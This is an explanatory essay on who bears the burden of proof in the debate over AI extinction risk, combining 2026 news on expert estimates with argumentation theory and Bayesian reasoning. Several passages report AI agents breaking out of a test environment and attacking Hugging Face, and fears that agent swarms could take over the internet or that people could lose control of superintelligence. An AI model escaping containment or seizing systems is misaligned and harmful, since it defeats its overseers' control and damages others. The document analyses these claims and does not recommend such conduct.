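# Burden of proof and extraordinary claims in the debate over AI risk

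## What the two sides claim about AI risk, and the basic terms

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim. A full description of one includes who bears it, which claim it applies to, what standard the support must meet, and what follows if the support is not provided. Courts have rules that settle these points in advance, but public debate does not, so people argue about who has to prove what as well as about the subject itself.

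Some researchers, executives and campaigners hold that artificial intelligence could cause an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. They worry most about superintelligence, a form of AI that does not yet exist and would far exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Their critics think the danger is improbable, or too speculative to guide policy. Each side tends to treat its own view as the default position, the one that holds if the argument is unresolved.

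On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the improvement of its most capable models. He feared, among other things, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could take over much of the internet. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* answered that such possibilities deserve serious investigation, but that whoever raises them must provide extraordinary evidence. Earlier, in *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) had put the burden of proof on developers instead, arguing that they must show their AI will be safe and secure, as with any other product.

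Yampolskiy was writing five years before Amodei's essay. A reader could accept both demands without contradiction, because one concerns a forecast about what agents will be able to do within a year and the other concerns a product that a company wants to sell.

### How extinction estimates became general news

Specialists had debated such arguments for years before a wider public heard them in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), backed him on X. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is more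 than 10%.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and brought familiar estimates of AI risk to a new audience. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had already estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. A survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024 and cited in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, found a median answer of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and an average between 15% and 20%. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most other people hear it as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

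Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*, President Trump dismissed the risks that Amodei and others had raised, saying they "won't happen". More estimates have followed. On 3 October the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft share prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

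### Five propositions

"AI is dangerous" and "AI is safe" each run several claims together. At least five need separating:

1. Someone will build superintelligence by a given date.
2. It could cause a catastrophe.
3. It probably will.
4. A given present system is safe to release.
5. There is good reason to adopt a given policy, such as a ban.

No claim on the list implies the one after it, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

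In Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Coxon says danger could rise sharply in 2027 or 2028, because AI systems may by then be able to do AI research and produce their own successors. In a public exchange of letters that same autumn, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander debated the assumptions behind such forecasts. Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to machines. He said that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that observation and experiment limit what it can know. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had outdone the last, including on simple sums that a critic had cited as evidence of their limits. He called further improvement the "default hypothesis". He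 conceded that progress will flatten at some point, but he knew of no compelling argument that this would happen just below human level.

Alexander also cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any benchmark. That is good evidence against the idea that machine abilities are largely unrelated, but it doesn't show how long the scores will keep rising. Even if Alexander is right about the trend, his argument as stated supports "eventually" rather than a particular year. Coxon's dates also require a rate of progress and a reason to expect that rate to hold or increase. Anyone who answers "not for decades" is also making a claim about timing and needs the same kind of support.

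The claim that AI *could* cause a catastrophe is much easier to defend, because it only requires describing a path on which no step is known to be impossible. Many sceptics accept it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction through a rogue superintelligence "is not an impossibility". To refute a claim that something could happen, one must show that every path to it is blocked. Homeland Security Newswire recalls a case in which physicists did this. In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others had only one mechanism to examine and could use known physics. They worked out whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found that they could not.

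Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. The nearest thing is a study by the research organisation RAND, which the Romanian news agency Mediafax describes, citing the journal *Nature*, in *Cât de real este riscul ca inteligența artificială să distrugă omenirea?* RAND examined scenarios involving nuclear weapons, biotechnology and deliberate changes to the atmosphere. It judged complete extinction infeasible in the nuclear scenarios but could not exclude it in the other two types. Being unable to exclude extinction leaves it possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Mediafax adds that such a disaster would take time, during which people might detect the system's actions and stop them.

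Strictly, "probably will" means a chance above one half, which is more than most of the famous estimates claim. If Hubinger's figure is only a little over 10%, he thinks survival is much more likely than extinction. Irving's 50% is exactly one half. Amodei's 25%, which Axios also reports, is his chance that things go "really, really badly", a wider category than extinction. Other warnings are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has just joined its board, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Multiplying the chance that a condition is met by the chance of the outcome if it is met gives an overall estimate. To take made-up numbers, someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and extinction a 20% chance if it does, gets a 10% chance of extinction by that route.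 Someone who agrees about the 20% but gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving in that time gets 1%.

Sceptics also make claims about likelihood. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and accept the burden of supporting that claim. They argue that AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and raw materials, that a superintelligence could do without humans only in a fully automated economy, and that each major step towards one would give people a checkpoint at which to intervene. Readers can test each of these reasons separately. Trump's "won't happen" is a stronger claim than "extremely unlikely" and therefore needs more support. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* instead asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible the sentence sounds. It is fair to suggest that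 AI might help against pandemics or asteroids, but a technology can lower several risks while carrying a large one of its own, so the comparison has no bearing on how large the risk from AI is.

The wording of these claims also changes as news outlets repeat them. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports a greater than 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone, which, read literally, describes what AI may become able to do, not what will happen. Axios took Hubinger to be giving the odds of extinction itself, which is the more natural reading of a figure with a deadline. The body of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the deadline as "within the next decade", but the summary above it gives "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. An argument for the later date may not support the earlier one.

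The safety of present systems is a separate question, and a speaker can take different positions on different propositions, as Hubinger does. The Financial Express reports that after his warning, he said the risk from currently available models remains low. He therefore has to support his forecast about future systems, but not the claim that today's chatbots threaten extinction, which he does not make. Evidence about present systems is also easier to get. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Yampolskiy says developers of such systems must show that they are safe whatever their capability, use or time in service. He admits that this standard is very hard to meet, and compares it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone. If no developer can meet it, the standard rules out release regardless of the evidence about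 a particular system.

Finally, arguments for a policy must address its drawbacks and effects as well as the danger. Miotti (2026), who runs the non-profit ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that states should act without waiting for another warning. In a second article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he adds that merely slowing development would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He therefore has to show that the threat is serious, that a ban would hold across countries, and that Amodei's milder proposal would fail, though a reader could accept the first point and reject the other two.

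People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe may still want regulation. The Persuasion article opposes a ban but supports independent expertise to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Pinker thinks that others exaggerate the extinction risk. But according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents seriously and asks for independent oversight. Richards and colleagues accept that extinction is possible and support some research on low-probability extinction events, but they deny that the risk deserves to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

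### Probability, odds, prior and Bayes factor

Arguments over "probably will" use a small vocabulary from probability theory. A probability here is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, or between 0% and 100%. Odds express the same belief as a ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. The Bayes factor measures the strength of that evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One rule connects them:

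new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

For example, a car has a warning light for brake fluid leaks. Among cars of this model and age, 1 in 100 has a leak, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The light comes on in 90% of cars with a leak and 9% of cars without one, so the Bayes factor is 90 divided by 9, or 10. When the light comes on, multiplying the prior odds by 10 gives odds of 10 to 99. The probability of a leak is then 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%.

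Counting cars shows why the figure is much lower than many people expect. Out of 10,000 cars, 100 have the leak, and the light comes on in 90 of those. It also comes on in 891 of the 9,900 cars without the leak. So the light comes on in 981 cars, and 90 of them have the leak. The light makes a leak about nine times more probable, but the car is still probably fine. The driver should still have it checked, because brakes matter and a check is cheap. The driver can decide to do this without believing that a leak is likely.

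If the driver also finds a damp patch under the car, and this too is ten times more probable with a leak than without, the odds rise to 100 to 99, slightly better than even. Multiplying again is valid only if the patch is a separate sign. Two lights wired to the same sensor would count as one. The same applies to the testimony of September 2026. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior staff tend to be more concerned. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks have worked at the same company and know many of the same arguments, so their three statements are stronger evidence than one, but much weaker than three independent findings would be.

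Starting points matter as much as evidence. With a Bayes factor of 10, someone who starts at even odds ends at a probability of about 91%, while someone who starts at odds of 1 to 9,999 ends at about 0.1%. Although both interpret the same evidence in the same way, the first person's odds are still 9,999 times the second's, and the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 50 percentage points to about 91.

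The Bayes factor also depends on which claim is under discussion. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Noahpinion lists this among Amodei's reasons for greater worry. The incident is strong evidence that today's agents are hard to contain, since it would be surprising if containment were reliable. Its weight as evidence for eventual extinction is disputable, because that depends on how much more probable such a break-out is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one where engineers make mistakes and then correct them. If it is about equally probable in both, the factor is close to 1 and the odds of extinction hardly change.

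Some critics object to putting any number on the risk. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the extinction risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork presented as mathematics. Michael Vermeer of RAND, as reported by Mediafax, says that some predictions rest on so many unverifiable assumptions that the discussion risks resembling one about faith. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the press hardly asked where the September figures came from. These are good reasons to distrust a "10%" given without support, but they don't show that the risk is zero, and Big Technology itself says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. Anyone who agrees with that has at least a vague probability in mind, and one can still ask what estimate they started with and which evidence has changed it.

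## Presumption and burden of proof in argumentation theory

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about which of them has the burden of proof. Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another and how they ought to, offers several ways to decide. Some theorists assign the burden based on which view or practice was there first, others based on what a speaker has said or the type of conversation. These approaches lead to conflicting answers even in a case as simple as a request to halt the training of an AI model.

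### The four parts of a burden

John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence, gave an example from outside the courtroom. A wants M to invest in A's property, while B wants M to keep his money. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If he is still in doubt when the discussion ends, he does nothing, which is what B wanted, so A alone carries what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, use the example to argue that burdens have much the same structure in ordinary conversation as in court.

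A's burden has four parts:

1. A bears it. B has no thesis to prove.
2. It applies to the claim that investing in the property will be profitable.
3. The standard is however much support M needs before he will act. B doesn't know how much that is, so he takes a risk if he stays silent, because a weak argument might be enough.
4. If A fails, M keeps his money.

The formal definition of burden of proof that Walton and Macagno use includes only the participants, the thesis and the standard of proof. It also needs to state what happens if the burden is not met, because people who agree on everything else may disagree about that. For example, two members of a hiring committee may agree that a candidate must show that she speaks fluent German, but if her test result is unclear, one may want to reject her and the other to test her again.

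The law uses several standards of proof. A civil claimant usually needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a case the court finds more convincing than the opposing one. Some civil claims require clear and convincing evidence, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Both sides of an argument can also have a burden of proof, with one side's heavier than the other's. Dare and Kingsbury's *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* defines a heavier burden as a rational requirement to provide better evidence or arguments than one's opponent must provide.

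### Whately and the occupied ground

Richard Whately, an English clergyman and logician, brought the legal idea of presumption into the theory of rhetoric. Whately (1828), in *Elements of Rhetoric*, described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground". A supposition with a presumption in its favor stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever disputes it. This does not make the supposition probable. When the law presumes a prisoner innocent, it requires the accuser to prove the charge. It does not require the court to take his innocence for granted, since the court would then free him at once, or require anyone to think that most prisoners are innocent.

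Whately compared a debater who forgets that he has the presumption to troops who could hold a fortress but march out to fight in the open. An innocent man who faces an unsupported charge does best to deny it and challenge his accuser to prove it. If he instead collects evidence of his innocence, it will often fall short of certainty and may even arouse suspicion.

Whately held that every existing institution has a presumption in its favour, because change is not a good in itself. Someone who wants a change must show that the present arrangement is inconvenient and that a better one is possible. On this view, the Protestant reformers had to justify each change they made to the Church but not the practices they kept. Whately saw a similar presumption against any "paradox", meaning a claim contrary to prevailing opinion. He did not think such claims absurd, and he held that a true one is all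 the more important because few people accept it yet. These presumptions can shift over time. The first preachers of Christianity had to show why anyone should believe them, but by his own day, Whately argued, the burden lay on those who rejected it.

An opposite presumption can also overturn the original one. If someone proposes to lift a restriction, opponents may say that every change needs a justification. She can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it prevents a greater evil. Whately also accepted that the presumption can lie on different sides for different people. An Anglican and a Presbyterian each need a reason to leave their own church, but not to stay in it.

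These concessions make Whately's account fairer but less able to settle disputes. He gives no general rule for choosing between the presumption against change and the presumption against restriction. *The allocation of the burden of proof in mixed disputes* (2010) contains the related criticism that his proposal does not work for everyday disputes in which both sides assert something and neither has the status quo in its favour.

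Whately also saw a disadvantage in having the presumption on one's side. People who grow up in a religion may never ask why they should accept it, so the first arguments they notice are objections. They may then suppose that they must answer every objection or give up their belief. Whately thought this was a mistake, because a true claim can face serious objections. He quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to a plenum (space completely full of matter) and objections to a vacuum, yet one of the two must be true.

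### Rules for when evidence runs out

Later philosophers treated presumption as a rule for acting when the evidence does not settle a question. Edna Ullmann-Margalit stated the rule in general form in 1983: if one fact holds, proceed as if a second one does, until you have sufficient reason to believe that it doesn't. For example, when a person has been missing for seven years without any news, courts in many countries proceed as if she were dead so that her heirs can inherit, and they stop doing so if she comes home. The rule lets people act while the facts are still unknown, but it leaves open what they should believe in the meantime.

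Ullmann-Margalit holds that such a rule needs a justification, and she allows for more than one. The presumed fact may usually be true in cases of that kind, one mistake may be worse than the opposite one, or people may simply need a way to reach a decision. She requires more of debaters than Whately, who lets them claim a presumption by pointing to what already exists. Beyond saying "the burden is on you", they must state which fact triggers the presumption and what everyone should then assume, and defend the rule that connects the two.

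Nicholas Rescher gave presumption a similar role in inquiry. People provisionally accept the evidence of their senses, their memories and apparently reliable witnesses unless something counts against it, since otherwise they could never begin inquiring. He also distinguished the burden a person takes on by making a claim from the burden of replying, which shifts between the two sides as evidence comes in. *Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) explains that the burden on the original claim, which Rescher called the initiating burden, stays fixed for the rest of the dialogue.

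### Burdens that come from speaking

Fred Kauffeld, an American scholar of rhetoric, warned in *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens in Acts of Proposing* (1997) against hastily applying legal presumptions to other arguments, especially those about future actions and policies. He studied the acts people perform by speaking, and found that two of them, accusing and proposing, create strikingly different duties.

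Suppose Ruth tells Sam that he left the gate open and let the dog out. She implies that he did wrong and openly expects an answer. Because a sensible person would not make such a charge carelessly, her listeners may assume that she has tried to find out the truth, and she must be ready to justify their trust. Sam can deny the charge, but on Kauffeld's analysis he must still explain the facts that make him look responsible, such as his muddy boots by the gate. Whately's accused man could simply deny the charge and wait, but the charge Whately had in mind was unsupported. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over cases where the accuser has made a credible effort to get the facts right.

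A proposer asks people to spend time on an idea they might otherwise ignore. She gets a hearing by committing to answer their doubts and objections. Kauffeld (1999) pointed out in *Dialectical tier argumentation as structured by proposing and advising* that advising carries different obligations from proposing.

A warning about AI can therefore create several duties at once. On this analysis, when Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", he owed his readers support for his claim about the companies' conduct, and the companies owed an answer. Someone who predicts extinction without blaming anybody has to support a forecast, while someone who proposes a ban has to answer objections to it.

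### Burdens that depend on the type of conversation

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton held that the burden of proof depends on the purpose of a dialogue. His *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* distinguishes types of dialogue by their approach to the burden of proof. These types include persuasion, inquiry, negotiation, information-seeking, deliberation and quarrelling. In a negotiation over a used car, for example, both people want a deal, so neither has an overall thesis to prove.

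Theorists have studied persuasion more than any other type of dialogue. At the opening, the parties settle who has to prove what, and to what standard. This global burden stays the same until the end. In a *dispute*, the parties hold contradictory theses, while in a *dissent*, one party holds a thesis and the other only doubts it. Wigmore's B can win a dissent without showing that the property is a bad investment.

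A local burden moves between the parties as they argue. Walton and Macagno illustrate this by continuing Wigmore's story. A cites a town planner who expects property values in the area to rise. B objects that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A admits it but says that many other experts agree. B's objection gave A something to answer, and A's reply does the same for B. Throughout the exchange, A has to persuade M that the investment is profitable. Similarly, in court the burden of persuasion stays with one party throughout a trial, while the burden of producing evidence can pass from one to the other.

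Deliberation begins with a practical question, such as where a group should have dinner, before anyone has defended an answer. Walton inferred that nobody has a global burden of proof at that point. He later wrote that deliberation has no burden of proof at all. Godden and Wells accept the first claim but reject the second. They distinguish proposing an option for consideration from recommending it as the one to choose. Someone who recommends a restaurant must be able to show that the group should go there, while someone who only proposes it must be able to show, if asked, that the group can or may go there. A person who proposes a restaurant that closed last year cannot meet even this weaker burden.

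They also call the opening stage a fiction, because in real arguments people discover what they disagree about one point at a time, and each new disagreement brings its own burden of proof. Walton and Macagno had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that nobody can judge whether an argument is relevant without some overall issue, and that context often reveals the issue when no one has stated it. Their reply is convincing for a conversation between two colleagues, but less so for the public argument about AI risk, whose participants joined at different times with different questions in mind. These participants may be able to infer a shared subject from the context, but probably not a shared standard of proof.

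### Testing "whoever asserts must prove"

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a procedure for resolving a difference of opinion. Under its rules, anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it if asked. *I Don’t Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) notes that the underlying maxim, "who asserts must prove", goes back to antiquity. In *A Pracmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002) ask what the burden covers, who bears it, what activates it and when the arguer has discharged it. Activation matters because nobody needs to argue for a claim that everyone present accepts.

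Suppose one member of a couple says that their old boiler will last the winter, and the other says that it won't. Both have asserted something, so each must give reasons if the other asks. The maxim works well here because it stops either of them from treating the other's failure to prove a claim as proof of the opposite. But it doesn't determine who should speak first or what the couple should do if both arguments are poor. One of the two claims is still true, as with Johnson's plenum and vacuum. The couple must decide whether to buy a new boiler before the cold weather comes, so they need a default in addition to the maxim.

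Suppose one of them only says, "I'm not convinced. Why would it fail?" This expresses doubt, which carries no burden of proof in pragma-dialectics. Godden and Wells explain that if the partner who predicts a breakdown replies, "Why do you doubt it?", theorists regard the reply as a fallacious shift of the burden onto someone who has claimed nothing.

The sceptic's exemption from the burden of proof covers only doubt. If the partner gives no good argument, the sceptic may conclude that nobody has shown that the boiler will fail, but not that it will last. If he recommends keeping it, he has to defend the recommendation. Likewise, a sceptic about AI catastrophe who says "I have seen no good argument for a 10% chance" has only expressed doubt, whereas one who calls catastrophe extremely unlikely has made a claim and has to defend it.

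A sceptic can also keep asking "why?" about each reason in turn. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker must defend every assertion that someone challenges. Rescorla (2009), in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, calls those who think so "dialectical egalitarians" and those who think some assertions shift the burden to the challenger "dialectical foundationalists". He counts Jonathan Adler, Robert Brandom, Adam Leite and Michael Williams among the foundationalists. On their view, a speaker who says that the earth existed before he was born might fairly wait for a reason to doubt it before defending it.

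Rescorla defends a broadly egalitarian view against several objections. He grounds the duty in reasoned discourse, in which people assess claims by exchanging arguments and counterarguments. His position therefore doesn't obviously require a politician to answer every hostile post online, since many such exchanges are not attempts to assess claims.

Rhode (2017), in *Dialogical Empiricism*, derives a similar duty from practical considerations. Over 95% of the philosophical dialogues in Rhode's sample aimed at persuading an opponent. Rhode argues that anyone with that aim would be prudent either to support or to withdraw a claim that the opponent questions, and to avoid premises that nobody could ever support. The argument is good for two people trying to convince each other, because an opponent who gets no answer has no reason to change his mind. It is weaker when the speaker wants to convince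 an audience, which may not share the opponent's doubt. A foundationalist can add that a series of "why?" questions has no natural end, while a board or parliament usually has to decide by a certain date.

### How a burden settles an undecided conflict

Computer models of argument can separate the effect of a burden from that of the evidence. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, label every argument accepted, rejected or undecided. An argument is accepted when every argument that attacks it is rejected, and rejected when at least one accepted argument attacks it. If two equally strong arguments attack each other and nothing else affects them, both remain undecided.

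The burden of persuasion applies at a later stage. An undecided argument that carries the burden then counts as rejected, unless it prevails over its rivals and none of its own steps are in doubt. In one example, a patient has suffered harm and it is unclear whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines. Before the burden is applied, liability is undecided. Under the Italian rule that Calegari and Sartor describe, the doctor must persuade the court that she was not negligent. Her argument remains doubtful, so it fails and she is liable.

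In another example, a woman has shot and killed a robber, and the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun. The prosecution must persuade the court that she did not act in self-defence, and because it cannot, the court acquits her. The decisive fact is uncertain in both cases, so the burden of proof alone determines who loses.

Calegari and Sartor offer two ways to complete the doctor's case. The court can hold her negligent without deciding whether she followed the guidelines, or it can hold her negligent and also accept that she did not follow them. Leaving the question open is closer to Whately's view that a presumption is not an estimate of what is likely, because it lets the doctor lose for lack of proof without a finding about what she did.

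### Gaskins and the hidden choice of a default

The legal scholar Richard Gaskins thought this power was dangerous. In *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992), he argued that a growing share of public argument tacitly takes the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong." When evidence is scarce, whoever sets the default can determine the result. Because the choice of default looks procedural, opponents may not notice that they should challenge it. His historical evidence included the US Supreme Court under Earl Warren, which he argued had shifted burdens of proof creatively to bring about progressive social change.

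In *The Enlightenment of Dialectics*, Klass and Faigenbaum (1994) describe another part of Gaskins's complaint, that such arguments sharpen existing divisions and make them harder to resolve. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, separates the book's familiar idea that burdens of proof are a way of dealing with uncertainty from its more controversial one, that modern arguers shift burdens by relying on everyone's ignorance of a hidden realm of values. A reader can accept the first idea and still doubt that values are hidden in this way.

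In a reply reported by Walton and Macagno, the American evidence scholar Ronald Allen pointed out that a court may legitimately draw conclusions from a lack of proof because it has to decide under uncertainty. Its standards are precise, and the parties know them before the trial. This is a strong defense of the courts, but it is much less applicable to the debate about AI risk, which has no such rules. A company can give something like Allen's answer if it publishes its standard of proof before it tests a model, but a commentator can't if they simply announce, without giving a reason, that the other side has the burden.

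### "We should halt training" and "we should continue"

Suppose the directors of an AI company meet while it is training a new model. Nora says, "We should halt training," and Paul says, "We should continue." Each asks the other for reasons.

| Account | Who has the burden | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whately | Nora | Training is the existing practice and a halt would be a change |
| Ullmann-Margalit | Nobody yet | The directors have no rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive |
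| Kauffeld | Both | Each is urging a course of action on the other directors |
| Walton | Both in a dispute; nobody at the start of a deliberation | It depends on whether the meeting began with two theses or an open question |
| Godden and Wells | Both | Each recommends an action and must show that the company should take it |
| Pragma-dialectics | Both | Each has advanced a standpoint and the other has questioned it |

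The accounts disagree partly because they address different problems. Whately and Ullmann-Margalit ask which position stands if the argument ends without a result, while Kauffeld and the pragma-dialecticians ask what speakers owe the people they address. Paul can therefore be right that continuing is the default and still owe Nora an argument.

Nora can also dispute which option is the default. She can describe the new model as the change, since nothing like it exists yet, while Paul can say that the company has been training models for years. Both descriptions are accurate, and Whately gives no way to choose between them. If the directors had halted training the week before, Paul would be the one asking for a change, although the evidence about the model would be the same.

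The directors could avoid this by agreeing, before they see the safety test results, whether to halt or continue training if the results are inconclusive. Suppose the results are inconclusive and the arguments about safety are equally strong. In Calegari and Sartor's model, the argument of whoever bears the burden of proof then fails, so training stops if Paul must show that continuing is safe and goes on if Nora must show that it is dangerous. Gaskins would tell the directors to argue openly about which rule to adopt, since in this case the rule determines whether training continues.

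Giving both of them a burden prevents either from winning by mere assertion, but the directors still need a default. If the meeting ends without a decision, the computers keep running. As in Wigmore's example, doing nothing gives one party what he wanted, in this case Paul, unless the directors have agreed otherwise.

Small changes of wording also change the duties. If Nora says only that the company *could* halt for a month, Godden and Wells would require her to show that a halt is possible. Her colleagues might ask whether the company's contracts allow it, or whether a month would achieve anything. If Paul says only that he isn't convinced by the case for a halt, he has no burden, but he has given no reason to continue either. If Nora accuses Paul of hiding bad test results, she must support the accusation and he must answer it, even though his answer may not settle whether to halt.

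The directors seem unlikely to find a simple rule for assigning the burden of proof. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers rules that assign it by the form of a claim, by degree of belief and by consequences, and concludes that all of them fail. The form of the claims doesn't help here, because "halt" can be restated as "do not continue" and "continue" as "do not halt". Degree of belief doesn't help when Nora and Paul each find the other's view improbable. Consequences look more promising, but how bad each mistake would be is part of what they disagree about.

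## Burdens on belief and burdens on action

A burden of proof can be epistemic, meaning what someone must show before other people should believe a claim, or practical, meaning what someone must show before an action, such as releasing or banning a system, may go ahead. Suppose Nora wants to halt a new model's training and Paul doesn't. Nora can have a good case even if she thinks the model is probably harmless, because she can argue that a month's delay would do little harm compared with what could go wrong. Paul may agree with her about the danger and still object because the delay would lose the company its largest customer. They are arguing about a practical burden.

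Emergency room doctors keep many patients with chest pain who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be far worse than testing the others unnecessarily. A doctor who believed that each of these patients was having a heart attack would often be wrong, but she is right to order the tests. A belief can also meet its burden of proof without justifying action. A farmer may know for certain that the river will flood his lower meadow and still be right not to build a wall, if the wall would cost more than the hay is worth.

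A person may have too little evidence to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe but enough to justify precautions against one. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what the precautions would require people to give up.

### Acting as if a claim is true

Argumentation theorists distinguish practical presumptions from cognitive ones. Shooting instructors teach a practical presumption when they tell beginners to treat every gun as loaded. Nobody has to believe that every gun is loaded. People follow the rule because they often can't be sure, and treating a loaded gun as unloaded is a much worse mistake than the reverse. A traveller relies on a cognitive presumption when she takes the departure time in a timetable as true because timetables are usually right.

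Different evidence defeats assumptions that people believe and assumptions they adopt only as precautions. A traveller who notices that her timetable is last year's loses her reason to believe there is a 9.10 train. A beginner who learns that someone was only guessing whether a gun was loaded should still point it at the ground, since the rule never depended on knowing whether it was loaded. Similarly, if a critic shows that a survey of AI researchers was badly designed, anyone who had accepted the survey's median as the true risk should stop doing so. But a government that had ordered safety tests because nobody knew the risk has no reason to cancel them, since the risk is still unknown.

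Bodlović's *On the strength of presumptions* adds that "strong" means different things in the two cases. Theorists usually measure a presumption's strength by how hard it is for a challenger to prove the contrary, but Bodlović argues that this measure fits only practical presumptions. A regulator might presume every new AI model dangerous and require extensive testing to overturn that, which would make the presumption strong without making any model more dangerous.

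### Why a threshold needs a decision

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treat the strength of an argument as a matter of degree. Evidence raises or lowers the probability of a conclusion, and there is no threshold at which an argument becomes a proof. A year later they applied this to the burden of proof. A court has to reach a practical decision, so it needs a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt". In many other discussions, people only want to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and the result need not cross a particular threshold. Someone whose estimate of AI catastrophe goes from 2% to 6% has changed her mind considerably, but asking whether the evidence has "met the burden" makes little sense until somebody specifies what she has to decide.

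Hahn and Oaksford concluded that theorists had too hastily transferred the burden of proof from law to everyday argument. Walton and Macagno disagree in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, and point out that ordinary arguments about facts often arise while people are making a decision. For example, two cyclists are deciding which path to take at a fork when one says there is construction work on the left-hand path and the other denies it. This is a good reason to keep using the burden of proof outside the courts, but it also supports Hahn and Oaksford's main point, because how sure the cyclists need to be depends on how long the other path is.

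Legal writers have worked out where a threshold should lie. *The Uncertainty of Proof* gives a formula for criminal trials, in which *P* is the probability of guilt, *D*<sub>i</sub> is the harm of convicting an innocent man and *D*<sub>g</sub> is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. A jury should convict only if the expected harm of acquitting, *P* × *D*<sub>g</sub>, is greater than the expected harm of convicting, (1 − *P*) × *D*<sub>i</sub>. This is the case when

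*P* > 1 / (1 + *D*<sub>g</sub>/*D*<sub>i</sub>)

The worse a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal, the higher the threshold. These harms don't affect *P*, which depends on the evidence.

The same reasoning explains when one side needs more evidence than the other. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) separate the duty to *possess* enough evidence for a view from the duty to *provide* it to others. They argue that the first duty is uneven only when people want the answer for a further purpose, such as acting on it. For example, someone about to walk across a building site needs better evidence that it is safe than that it is unsafe. If she were only curious, the standard would be the same for both answers.

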